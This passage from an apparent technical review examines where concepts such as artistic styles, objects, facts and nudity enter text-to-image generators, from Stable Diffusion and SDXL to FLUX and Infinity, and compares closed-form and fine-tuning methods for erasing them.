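The way each method chooses its value may explain why ReFACT works at almost any depth and DiffQuickFix only at layer 0. By layer 5, the vector for "Gogh" has already received contributions from ten attention and MLP layers. DiffQuickFix replaces only what one more attention layer would add, so those earlier contributions remain. At layer 0, the vector contains just the word and its position, and all the later layers build on the edited result. ReFACT's search can choose any output that moves the end vector far enough, including one that cancels what earlier layers contributed. This explanation follows from the architecture, but neither group tested it. If it is right, DiffQuickFix's failure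 at layers 1 to 11 may reflect its choice of targets as much as where the encoder holds a style.

### What an encoder edit leaves in place

Neither method changes the UNet. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, give a formal account of what follows from that. They write the generator as a text encoder $\tau$ followed by a fixed image network. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that the image network draws a certain concept when it receives the text vectors $z$. For a prompt $p$, the probability of seeing the concept is then

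$$h(\tau(p)) \quad\text{before the edit}, \qquad h(\tau'(p)) \quad\text{after it}.$$

The function $h$ is the same in both expressions because editing the encoder changes the vectors it produces for a prompt but does not change how the image network responds to any given vectors. If the edited encoder still maps a prompt to the old vectors, or to others with a high $h$, the prompt still produces the concept.

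After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the edit worked on most rewordings, including "tormented Dutch artist" and the misspelling "van gog". But "Starry night painting", which shares no token with "Van Gogh", still brought the style back. When they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris, because the edit changed what the tower's name produced but not the UNet's association of the tower with the city.

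An encoder edit can cover many more prompts than this if it changes more than one matrix. Farashah and colleagues fine-tune the encoder until a second network can no longer distinguish the token vectors of prompts containing the concept from those of matched harmless prompts. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three collections of prompts designed to get around safety measures. The average share of prompts that produced nudity fell from 92.6% to 1.1%, compared with 43.4% for UCE. However, all of these prompts still passed through the edited encoder.

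Because the text encoder is a separate component, an edited one can also be used in another generator. Lee and colleagues put edited CLIP encoders into FLUX, which also reads the prompt through T5. On one set of adversarial prompts, FLUX produced nudity 88.4% of the time with its original CLIP encoder, 57.9% with the DiffQuickFix encoder, and 37.9% with a HiRM encoder. T5 was unedited in these tests and could still pass on the concept. Anyone who can run an edited copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can also undo the edit completely by putting the original CLIP encoder back.

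## Do the tracing results hold for Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd?

DiffQuickFix edits the first self-attention layer of the text encoder because causal tracing picked out that layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For another generator, the method has the same justification only if tracing finds the same site there. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, by Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), reports that two newer generators lack it. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the original traces, extended them to Stable Diffusion 2.1, OpenJourney, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd. OpenJourney is a Stable Diffusion model that its makers fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, Midjourney. The traces differ most between the Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 models and the other two:

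| Model | Text encoder | Single causal state in the encoder? | UNet layers that restore the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One CLIP encoder | Yes | Many |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One larger CLIP encoder | Yes | Many |
| SDXL | Two CLIP-type encoders | No | About 5% |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | No | None with a strong effect |

For SDXL, 5% is about 11 of the UNet's 227 layers. The figure is rough because it depends on the cut-off between faithful and unfaithful images. In their appendix, the team call the same distribution only "slightly sparse".

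Basu, Rezaei and colleagues conclude that a single causal state appears only when a generator uses just one CLIP encoder. A handful of models is weak evidence for a general rule, but the architectures give some reason to expect it. If a trace restores a state in one of SDXL's two encoders, the UNet still receives a noisy version of "Van Gogh" from the other. Restoring one part at a time then finds no causal state, even if the first self-attention layer plays the same role in both encoders as it does in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Restoring that layer in both encoders at once would test this explanation.

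T5 has no causal mask, so every token can draw on every other from the first layer. Noise in "Van Gogh" therefore also reaches the vector for "house", and restoring the clean state at "Gogh" repairs only one of the affected tokens. T5 also seems to build up concepts gradually, as the Diffusion Lens images showed. The absence of a single causal state therefore doesn't prove that these encoders hold less knowledge than CLIP.

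The UNet traces are no easier to use for editing. If many layers can each restore an object on their own, an editor would have to change all of them to remove it. Many of these layers also contain nonlinear functions, so no single least-squares formula can rewrite a whole layer.

### A different prompt for a few layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues therefore developed another method, LocoGen, which involves no corruption. Every cross-attention layer in the UNet normally receives the same token vectors, but LocoGen gives a few adjacent layers the vectors of a different prompt. For the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh", two layers might receive "a painting" at every denoising step while the others still receive the full prompt. If the generated house lacks Van Gogh's brushwork, the UNet had been getting the style through those two layers.

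The method has to find the right layers by search. With $M$ cross-attention layers and a run of $m$, there are $\binom{M}{m}$ possible choices, which for five of SDXL's 70 layers is about 12 million. Restricting the search to adjacent layers leaves $M-m+1$, or 66. For each starting layer $j$ and each prompt $T_i$, the team generate a picture $I_i^{(j)}$ and compute how well it still matches the original prompt. For styles and objects, they pick the run with the lowest average:

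$$j^* = \arg\min_j \; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{CLIPScore}\bigl(T_i,\, I_i^{(j)}\bigr)$$

For facts, the replacement prompt names the new answer, such as "Joe Biden" for "The President of the United States", and the selected run is the one whose pictures match that prompt best on average.

The run length $m$ should be the smallest that changes the attribute enough to meet a CLIP score threshold. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score for a style stopped falling after two layers, so $m$ was set to two. For the other models, the search for $m$ stayed near the same share of the network.

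Causal tracing tests whether restoring one state is enough to bring an attribute back. LocoGen tests whether a few layers need to read the attribute, by removing it from their input while keeping the original prompt in the other layers. For facts, it also shows that a few layers are enough to introduce a new answer. The team calls the result a direct effect, in contrast to the indirect effect measured by tracing, but the altered layers still affect the image through all the layers that follow.

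LocoGen avoids two weaknesses of the traces. Its replacement input is an ordinary prompt instead of noise, so the network receives the kind of input it was trained on. LocoGen also transfers only text vectors, so it can't copy in parts of a partly generated clean image, as restoring a UNet layer may.

Basu and colleagues may have seen little effect from cross-attention because they restored one layer at a time, while a style may need two or more. LocoGen's results also fit this explanation. However, LocoGen searches only the cross-attention layers, so it can show where information about a style enters the image network but not which network stores the style.

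### Where each attribute enters

The team used prompts about artists' styles, about objects and characters such as Snoopy, and about who holds an office. The table gives the first layer of each run they found:

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
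| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 or 5 |
| DeepFloyd | Varies | Varies | Varies | 3 |

The last column has two numbers where Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report different run lengths in different places. Their list of chosen values has 3 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 5 for SDXL, but their main text has 2 for style in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3 for style and facts in SDXL. The runs cover at most 7% of the cross-attention layers in SDXL and a fifth in the other Stable Diffusion models.

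The layer numbers for the smaller models are also ambiguous. In one experiment, the team start at layer 8 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and extend the run to nine of the model's 16 cross-attention layers. A run that long fits only if they number the layers from 1, which makes layer 8 the first cross-attention layer in the up blocks. But their appendix numbers the key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31. Under that numbering, a run of two starting at number 8 would cover the key and value matrices of a single layer in the down blocks.

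OpenJourney has the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the team take as a sign that the locations depend more on architecture than on training data. But OpenJourney was fine-tuned from a model that already worked, and fine-tuning may have left the layers' roles unchanged. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better test because it has a similar UNet and a different text encoder. Its locations for objects and facts shifted by a layer or two, which the team suggest may be due to the encoder.

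SDXL's locations are easier to identify and can be compared with other researchers' findings. *SDXL* (2023) describes moving most of the attention layers to the lower-resolution parts of the UNet, in stacks of two or ten. The 70 cross-attention layers form 11 stacks. Layer 45 is in the second stack of the first up block, and layer 15 is in the second stack of the last down block. Each run lies entirely within its stack of ten.

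Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024), in *InstantStyle*, identified the same two stacks with a different kind of input, a reference picture, which the add-on IP-Adapter feeds into SDXL through a second set of keys and values. They compared the effect of each stack and found that the stack containing layer 45 controlled colour, material and atmosphere, while the stack containing layer 15 controlled layout. Layout isn't quite the same as an object's identity, so the agreement is closer for style. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) also lists both stacks among the four that most affect the pictures of SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate a picture in a single step.

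Researchers have since used such divisions to apply the style of one picture to the content of another. *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024) does this with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a network's weight matrices. It trains these additions in only two blocks of SDXL, one for content and one for style. According to *UnZipLoRA* (2024), this split is too coarse to recover a subject's appearance without the original picture's style, and using more blocks improved the results.

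Hu (2026), in *Abstract-LoRA*, divides the content further by replacing the prompt one block at a time. The main prompt was "A woman taking a selfie in a plain background". Hu changed the person without changing the background by giving one block a version about a man, and did the reverse by giving another block the phrase "a complex background". "Objects" may therefore cover several things that enter SDXL at different places, which a search for a single run would miss.

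The words written inside an image enter through yet another set of layers. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, used prompts such as "A sign that says" followed by a word. They gave a prompt with a different word to one cross-attention layer at a time and used text-recognition software to read the resulting image. Of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers, numbers 55 to 57 in their count had the strongest effect, though the effect was more spread out than in the other models they tested.

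To check whether these layers do anything else, Staniszewski and colleagues gave them a prompt with a different word and a different scene, while every other layer kept the original prompt. The picture showed the new word but kept the old scene. In SDXL, its similarity to the original scene description was 0.724, against 0.440 for the new one. This is stronger evidence of specialization than a fall in a single score, because replacing the prompt in a layer can also lower the score by damaging the picture. Replacing the prompt in too many layers caused unwanted changes, such as stray lettering on a robot's chest.

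### How convincing are the changed pictures?

To check LocoGen without CLIP, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues showed five people 132 pairs of pictures, 33 from each model except DeepFloyd. Each pair consisted of an unaltered picture and one for which the located layers had received the replacement prompt. The raters judged on a scale from 1 to 5 how far the attribute had changed. The team count a rating of 2 or more as confirmation, and 92.58% of the ratings met that standard. Higher standards separate the attributes more clearly:

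| Attribute | Rated 2 or more | Rated 4 or more | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.28% | 37.50% | 13.89% |
| Objects | 92.22% | 62.22% | 39.44% |
| Facts | 100.00% | 86.67% | 59.17% |

So the located layers nearly always have some effect, but replacing their input usually leaves part of a style in place. The part that remains may enter through other layers. This replacement worked best for facts, although the study covered only two, the British monarch and the US president. All the rated pairs came from located layers, so the ratings don't show how much better these layers are than others.

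DeepFloyd doesn't fit the pattern of one location per attribute. The run of layers that changes the British monarch starts at layer 6, while the one for the US president starts at layer 12. The team conclude that the location depends on the prompt. Their examples suggest it may depend more on the concept, though there are too few to be sure. The location is layer 12 for all the Van Gogh prompts, whether they describe a house, a tree or women at work, and layer 16 for the Monet prompts. The prompts for Snoopy and a cat share layer 3.

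The most influential layer in DeepFloyd also doesn't always vary with the prompt. Staniszewski and colleagues searched with 200 prompts requesting different words and found that one of DeepFloyd's 22 cross-attention layers clearly had the strongest effect. Drawing a requested word may be more uniform than drawing different people or painters, because the model always has to copy letters from the prompt.

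### Editing only the located layers

LocoGen changes a layer's input while the model runs. To make the change permanent, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues use a closed-form edit called LocoEdit. They collect prompts that contain the concept, pair each with a version that doesn't, and solve TIME's least-squares problem for the key and value matrices of the located layers. Unlike TIME, LocoEdit uses only the last subject token, which it takes from many prompts. It also changes far fewer matrices: 4 of the 32 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, if a run of two means two layers, and at most 10 of the 140 in SDXL. The team set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 0.01 for every model.

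LocoEdit removed styles, altered characters and updated office-holders in all the models except DeepFloyd. For styles, the CLIP score fell most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney and less in 2.1 and SDXL. LocoEdit updated facts about equally well in all four. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it removed styles about as well as DiffQuickFix and two fine-tuning methods, and updated facts better than DiffQuickFix. It did slightly worse on objects, which the team think is because it changes an object's distinctive features without replacing the whole object. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, DiffQuickFix sometimes failed to update the monarch or the president, but LocoEdit succeeded in the team's example pictures.

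They also checked for side effects with 320 ordinary prompts, which placed 80 common objects in four settings. The unedited model's average CLIP score was 30.04. After a style edit, the average was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with DiffQuickFix. After an object edit, it was 29.40 with LocoEdit and 29.32 with DiffQuickFix. LocoEdit therefore did less damage when removing a style, but the difference for objects was negligible. The prompts didn't include concepts closely related to the edited ones, where TIME did the most damage.

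Justifying the choice to edit only the located layers requires a comparison with editing all of them. The team report that editing every layer sometimes gave wrong results for objects and facts where editing layer 6 gave the right ones. They support this with a few example pictures but give no success rates.

Results from SDXL offer some indirect support. TIME edits every cross-attention layer, and He, Zhang and Zhao needed a $\lambda$ of 50 to make it work on SDXL. LocoEdit, which edits only a few layers, produced sensible pictures with a $\lambda$ of 0.01. Editing fewer layers may limit the damage from an edit that is otherwise too strong, though the two groups used different prompts and targets.

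### Why the edit fails with T5

In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found layers to edit, but LocoEdit produced meaningless images. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, T5. Because T5 has no masking, information about Van Gogh can spread to any token in the prompt, before or after the name. The team confirmed from T5's attention weights that earlier tokens draw on later ones. An edit that changes the output for "Gogh" alone therefore leaves the information in the other tokens untouched. The team warn that changing the output for all of them could destroy much of what the model needs to draw the rest of the scene.

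This would better explain an edit that had no effect, with DeepFloyd still generating images in Van Gogh's style, than one that made the images meaningless. To make them meaningless, the edit must have disturbed the outputs for many vectors besides the intended one, which the small $\lambda$ does little to prevent.

DeepFloyd's attention layers also work differently. According to Staniszewski and colleagues, the layers combine keys and values from the image with those from the text, so the edited outputs compete with image features for attention. The team didn't test these possibilities separately, for example by trying a larger $\lambda$. LocoGen avoids the problem by replacing every token's vector with one from a real prompt, which gives the layers a consistent set of inputs. The same replacement also works in some transformer-based generators when adapted to their attention layers.

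### Removing a style by switching off neurons

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also tried to trace styles to individual neurons within the layers they had found in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A neuron here is one of the 1,280 coordinates of the key or value vector that a layer computes. They ran prompts with and without an artist's name through the key and value matrices and recorded each neuron's output at the last subject token. They then ranked the neurons by z-score, which measures how far apart the two groups of outputs are relative to their spread, and set the top-ranked neurons to zero during generation.

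Switching off 50 neurons, about 4% of the total, visibly weakened the styles of painters such as Monet and Picasso, and switching off 100 weakened them further. The CLIP score between the pictures and the artist's name fell for all five artists in the comparison. Switching off more neurons also lowered the quality of the pictures, probably because the same neurons help represent other things.

The test is fairly lenient. The team measured the effect on prompts it had already used to rank the neurons, so it's unclear how well the selection carries over to new descriptions of the same painter. The team also compared the results with those from the unaltered model and from LocoGen's replacement prompt, but not with those from switching off 100 random neurons.

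The individual coordinates of a key or value vector also don't necessarily have a meaning of their own. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but cross-attention takes a weighted average of the values and multiplies it by another matrix. Rotating the value coordinates within an attention head and undoing the rotation in the next matrix would therefore produce exactly the same pictures from a different set of "neurons". Applying the same rotation to the queries and keys wouldn't change the pictures either. The experiment is thus better evidence that a style depends on a small part of these layers' output than that particular neurons store it.

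## Where do concepts enter in diffusion transformers and autoregressive image models?

TIME, UCE and LocoEdit all rely on a property of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers: for a given prompt, a token's key and value in each layer stay the same at every denoising step and in every picture. Some newer generators lack this property. Most of them replace the UNet with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the noisy latent into patches, treats each patch as a token and passes the sequence through a stack of similar blocks. For editing, losing the UNet matters less than how the prompt enters the blocks, which varies between models:

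| Generator | How the prompt reaches the image | Are the text keys and values fixed by the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α, SANA | Cross-attention to the text encoder's output | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX | Joint attention over text and image tokens, plus a summary vector of the prompt | No |
| Z-Image | Joint attention with the same weights for text and image | No |
| Infinity | Cross-attention to the text encoder's output | Yes |

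PixArt-α and SANA are diffusion transformers, but they process the prompt much as Stable Diffusion does, so the reasoning behind TIME also applies to them. It applies to Infinity too, although Infinity doesn't generate images by removing noise. The reasoning is harder to apply to models that use joint attention.

### Text vectors that change from block to block

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, text and image tokens pass through the network together. Every token can attend to both text and image tokens, and each block updates the text vectors as well as the image (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*). Let $c_i^{(l,t)}$ be the vector of text token $i$ when it enters block $l$ at denoising step $t$. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this vector is the encoder's output $c_i$ for every $l$ and $t$. In FLUX, it also depends on the noise level and the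 partly denoised image.

The least-squares formula needs a fixed input vector for the concept, but a FLUX block receives a different one at each step and for each picture. An editor could record many of these vectors from sample runs and include them all in the sum. The formula would still have an exact solution, but the edit would require sample runs as well as a pair of short texts, and it would fit the recorded vectors only on average.

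The matrices are also no longer independent. In Stable Diffusion, editing one layer doesn't change the text vectors that the others receive, but in FLUX, editing the first block changes the text vectors that enter the second. A solution for the second block computed from the unedited model therefore fits inputs that the block no longer receives.

Finally, the key and value matrices for the text are no longer the only route by which a concept reaches the image. Joint attention can copy information about Van Gogh from the vector for "Gogh" into other text tokens and into image tokens, where later blocks can read it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also compress the prompt into one summary vector, which a small MLP uses to adjust activations throughout the network. Kumar and colleagues found that they also had to change this route to suppress a concept reliably.

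### One set of weights for text and image

Z-Image goes a step further by using the same matrices for both kinds of token. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, studied what this does to concept erasure. If the rows of $H_{img}$ and $H_{txt}$ are the image and text vectors that enter a block, the keys are

$$K = \begin{bmatrix} H_{img}W_K \\ H_{txt}W_K \end{bmatrix}$$

and the queries and values have the same form. Adding a change $\Delta$ to $W_K$ therefore shifts the image keys by $H_{img}\Delta$. With a rank-one edit for "Van Gogh", every patch whose vector has a component along the edited direction moves, whatever the picture shows. UCE's preservation set doesn't prevent this because it lists text concepts, not patches.

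Jiang and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they fine-tuned the shared matrices with methods designed for Stable Diffusion and FLUX, because Z-Image then generated noise. Their remedy is to apply the change only to text tokens:

$$H' = HW + S\,H\,\Delta W$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with zeros for image tokens and ones for text tokens. This in effect gives the text its own copy of each matrix. With this fix, UCE no longer disturbs the image tokens directly, but example pictures from an edit against nudity still have severe artifacts. Two fine-tuning methods with the same fix left some of the nudity in place. Z-Erase itself also relies on training. It adjusts small additions to the weights and pursues erasure only while the loss on unrelated concepts stays within a set tolerance.

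They also tried finding the concept's token in the prompt and setting all attention to it to zero, which changes no weights. This removed the concept, but misspelling "Eiffel" as "Eiffle" in the prompt brought the Eiffel Tower back.

### How much a token adds to the image

Researchers have adapted many tools for studying language models to image generators, but often only to those with a UNet. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for patching, ablating and steering image generators, and demonstrates it on UNet models. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) uses attention contribution, a measure that requires no corrupted run and no search through the layers.

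An attention layer consists of several heads, which carry out the attention computation in parallel with their own matrices. For image token $i$ and text token $j$, the contribution in one block is

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Bigl\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{i,j}^{h}\, v_j^{h}\, W_O^{h} \Bigr\rVert_2$$

where $a_{i,j}^h$ is the weight that the image token gives to the text token in head $h$, $v_j^h$ is the text token's value, and $W_O^h$ is the matrix that turns the head's result into an addition to the image token's vector. The contribution is thus the length of what the text token adds to the image token. A token with a high attention weight but a short value adds little, and heads that add opposite vectors cancel out.

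Zarei and colleagues average this over all image tokens and over many prompts and random seeds, using only the text tokens that name the concept, and rank the blocks by the result. A large addition may not visibly change the image, so they check the ranking by giving the top blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert". This is the same test as in LocoGen, except that the blocks don't have to be adjacent. In PixArt-α, they swap the text input to cross-attention. In FLUX, they run the model on both prompts and replace the text vectors entering the chosen blocks with those from the neutral run.

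They applied the method to 1,279 concepts, including 1,108 artists' styles as well as celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. They describe knowledge as highly concentrated in SANA and more diffuse in PixArt-α, based on how often each block appears among the top 40% for different concepts. This shows that different concepts in SANA tend to enter through the same blocks, but not that a single concept needs only a few blocks. By their count, SANA also has only 10 blocks to choose from, compared with 28 in PixArt-α and 57 in FLUX.

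The replacement test measures how many blocks a concept needs. In FLUX, replacing the prompt in two blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, while animals were much harder to remove. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12, nearly half of the network. A style counts as removed when a model trained to compare artistic styles scores the new pictures as about as far from the original style as pictures made from a prompt that never mentioned it.

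Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the groups of artists, and the output described abstract, simple styles as needing fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. This is weak evidence, because a language model can generate a plausible theme for almost any grouping. The number of blocks may also depend on how strongly PixArt-α imitates each style, since a faint imitation should disappear after fewer replacements than a strong one.

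They also compared the ranking with an exhaustive search over all runs of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the style-similarity score by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six top-ranked blocks. Attention contribution therefore achieved most of the reduction about 28 times faster. But the ranking could choose blocks from anywhere in the network, and its six still did worse than the best six adjacent ones, so the blocks where a token adds most aren't exactly the ones with the largest effect. The measure has a further weakness in FLUX, because it follows the tokens that name the concept, and other tokens may hold some of the same information by the later blocks.

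Zarei and colleagues used these rankings to choose which blocks to fine-tune, not to make closed-form edits. They trained five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to remove an artist's style, and nine to teach the model a new subject from a few photographs. For 30 artists whose styles the model imitated well, training five blocks removed the style about as well as training all 28. It also preserved other styles better, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

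### The block that gives FLUX its curls and seasons

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that block 18 of FLUX.1 has a large effect on certain visual attributes. Blocks are numbered from zero, so this is the last of the 19 blocks that have separate weights for text and image. The 38 blocks after it handle both as a single stream.

In one test, FLUX.1 ran normally except that block 18 added nothing to the 4,096 image patches. The pictures no longer followed the prompt's description of how curly a person's hair was, what expression a face had or which season a tree was shown in. The 38 later blocks didn't restore these attributes, although they still had access to the text tokens.

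This test removes a state instead of restoring one, so it gives good evidence that FLUX.1 needs block 18 for these attributes, but weaker evidence that they enter only there. All the interventions Butt and colleagues describe concern block 18, and removing the whole contribution of a neighbouring block might do similar damage. They did show that the effect doesn't come from the patches with the largest activations. Block 18's update is more than 100 times as large at a few isolated patches as at a typical patch, but leaving out the largest 1% did not change the attribute.

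Their main result is about attributes that come in degrees. They generated pictures with five levels of each attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and recorded what block 18 added. The intermediate levels did not lie on the straight line between the two extremes. When they pushed the activations along that line during generation, the hair tended to stay straight and then change abruptly, whereas following a fitted curve produced wavy hair in between. Edits that move only part of the way towards a target might therefore have trouble producing an intermediate result. TIME's partial edits worked for the proportion of women among CEOs, which is a property of many pictures, but they might not work as smoothly for a property of a single picture.

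### From coarse grids to fine ones

Infinity is an autoregressive image model, which builds a picture from parts it has already generated, much as a language model continues a text. Its parts are whole grids of image codes at increasing resolution. With $r_s$ as the grid at scale $s$ and $y$ as the prompt, the probability of a picture is

$$p(r \mid y) = \prod_{s=1}^{S} p(r_s \mid r_1,\dots,r_{s-1},\,y).$$

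The model generates each grid in one pass. Early grids set the layout and later ones add detail, so a concept can enter at a particular scale as well as a particular layer, and at some grid positions more than others.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, introduced a method called LoCo that covers all three dimensions. It computes a score for every combination of layer $l$, scale $s$ and position $p$:

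$$\mathrm{Score}_{l,s,p} = \Bigl\lVert \Bigl[\,\sum_{j\in I} a_{p,j}^{1} v_j^{1};\ \dots;\ \sum_{j\in I} a_{p,j}^{H} v_j^{H}\Bigr] \Bigr\rVert_2$$

where $I$ is the set of tokens that name the concept. This is close to attention contribution, but it omits the output matrix and puts the heads' results side by side instead of adding them, so they can't cancel. LoCo averages the score over many prompts, selects the top 5% of combinations, and gives those positions the text of a neutral prompt.

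Jiang and colleagues' tests on Infinity support the ranking. Replacing the text at the top 5% lowered the CLIP score for the target concept from 0.284 to 0.185, compared with 0.252 for a random 5% and 0.282 for the bottom 5%. The random replacement also lowered the score for the rest of the scene from 0.312 to 0.264, while replacing the top 5% left it at 0.311.

The selected combinations were also stable for a given concept. Their overlap (combinations in both sets as a percentage of those in either) was about 90% between random seeds and 84% between prompts. Between different concepts, it was only 4.4%. Two random selections of 5% of the combinations would overlap by about 2.6%, so different concepts seem to share hardly more combinations than expected by chance.

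Scale appears to matter greatly. Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the signal they intercept is in the two coarsest scales, before any fine spatial layout exists. Their method locates single grid positions, but the exact position matters less than that might suggest. When they fine-tuned Infinity-8B to remove nudity, choosing updates by layer and scale left 87 detections, and adding position reduced this to 75.

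Replacing text during generation needs no training, but it harms ordinary pictures. The table gives the number of nudity detections on 4,703 prompts from I2P, with quality measured on ordinary MS-COCO captions:

| Infinity-8B | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 |
| LoCo, replacing text | 55 | 52.42 | 28.03 |
| LoCo, fine-tuning | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |
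| MACE, adapted to Infinity | 103 | 31.05 | 30.12 |

The rise in FID from 29.3 to 52.4 is hard to reconcile with the almost unchanged background score in the earlier comparison. One explanation is that the model receives the neutral text at the selected positions even when an MS-COCO caption has nothing to do with nudity. MACE is the only method in the table with a closed-form step, which maps the concept's text vectors to neutral outputs in cross-attention before fine-tuning. It removed less nudity than LoCo's fine-tuning and reduced quality slightly more.

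LoCo gave similar results on HunyuanImage-3.0, where replacing text reduced detections from 652 to 80 and raised FID from 26.4 to 48.3. It is less clear how well the division into scales fits this model. The LoCo paper treats it as a next-scale autoregressive model, but *Z-Erase*, which has the same first author, lists it among single-stream diffusion transformers.

A closed-form edit can directly use only part of this map. Each layer applies the same weight matrices at every scale and position, so an editor can choose which layers to change but can't limit an ordinary weight change to the coarse scales.

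### UCE and LocoEdit on current generators

Kumar and colleagues compared their own method, BLOCK, with both closed-form methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity. They removed 10 styles and 20 kinds of object, one at a time, and had the vision-language model LLaVA classify the generated pictures. For styles, two human raters agreed with each other on 89 pictures, and LLaVA agreed with them on 84 of those.

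The table gives percentages. The "unedited" rows are derived from LLaVA's accuracy on the original models. They are needed to interpret the other rows because these models often fail to produce a requested style even before editing.

| Model | Method | Removed style absent | Objects recognized after a style edit | Removed object absent | Other objects recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Unedited | 37.9 | 94.3 | 5.7 | 94.3 |
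| | LocoEdit | 41.5 | 84.6 | 37.9 | 85.8 |
| | UCE | 61.8 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| | BLOCK | 69.6 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 93.0 |
| FLUX | Unedited | 68.2 | 95.3 | 4.7 | 95.3 |
| | LocoEdit | 66.5 | 83.4 | 35.8 | 91.2 |
| | UCE | 67.4 | 76.6 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| | BLOCK | 88.6 | 96.4 | 93.2 | 96.6 |
| Infinity-2B | Unedited | 61.2 | 95.6 | 4.4 | 95.6 |
| | LocoEdit | 81.3 | 62.5 | 85.7 | 68.1 |
| | UCE | 68.6 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 69.3 |
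| | BLOCK | 86.8 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 84.5 |
| Infinity-8B | Unedited | 36.8 | 96.4 | 3.6 | 96.4 |
| | LocoEdit | 80.1 | 63.5 | 88.7 | 70.5 |
| | UCE | 76.8 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 69.4 |
| | BLOCK | 85.4 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 95.7 |

UCE and LocoEdit had no measurable effect on styles in FLUX. LLaVA failed to find the requested style in about two thirds of the images from the edited models, but it failed just as often on images from the unedited model. Both edits also made objects harder to recognize. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, LocoEdit did almost nothing to styles either.

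LocoEdit's results fit the distinction between fixed and changing text vectors. It removed 86–89% of objects in the two Infinity models but only 36–38% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. However, Kumar and colleagues also chose the layers differently for the latter two models, because they considered LocoEdit's usual localization unsuitable for changing text vectors. They set the keys and values to zero in three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP score fell on 100 ordinary captions. They then edited layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX for every concept.

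Such a test finds layers that matter for prompts in general, which may not be the ones that matter for Van Gogh. It also selected a very different part of FLUX from the block Butt and colleagues studied. Zarei and colleagues' two-run replacement, which they used on FLUX, could have located layers for each concept separately. LocoEdit's failure may therefore be due as much to the substitute localization, or to editing only three layers, as to the formula.

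UCE, which edits every layer, departs from this pattern: it removed more objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX than in Infinity. It did so even though it computes its edit from the text encoder's vectors, which change before later blocks receive them, possibly because each block adds its update to a text vector instead of replacing it. The original vector for "dog" would then remain part of the input to later blocks, and an edit designed for it would still have some effect.

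An edit can still damage the model's output when the text vectors are fixed. After a style edit in Infinity-8B, LLaVA recognized the requested object in 63–69% of pictures, down from 96%. On FLUX, UCE reduced nudity detections on I2P from 605 to 173, but FID (lower is better) rose from 21.3 to 30.7. BLOCK reduced detections to 153 with an FID of 22.8.

BLOCK acts before the text vectors begin to change. All four models have a layer that converts the text encoder's output to the size the image network uses. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to reproduce the layer's output from a large set of features, only 32 of which are active for any token. To remove "Van Gogh", BLOCK finds the features that are active for those tokens and rewrites their output weights so that their combined output matches that of an empty token. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, it does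 the same for the MLP that processes the summary vector.

Training the transcoder takes about 10 to 100 minutes per model and doesn't involve running the image network. Each removal then takes about a second or less and needs no further training. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tried UCE's formula at a similar point in FLUX, its embedding layers, with mixed results, so location alone probably doesn't explain BLOCK's advantage.

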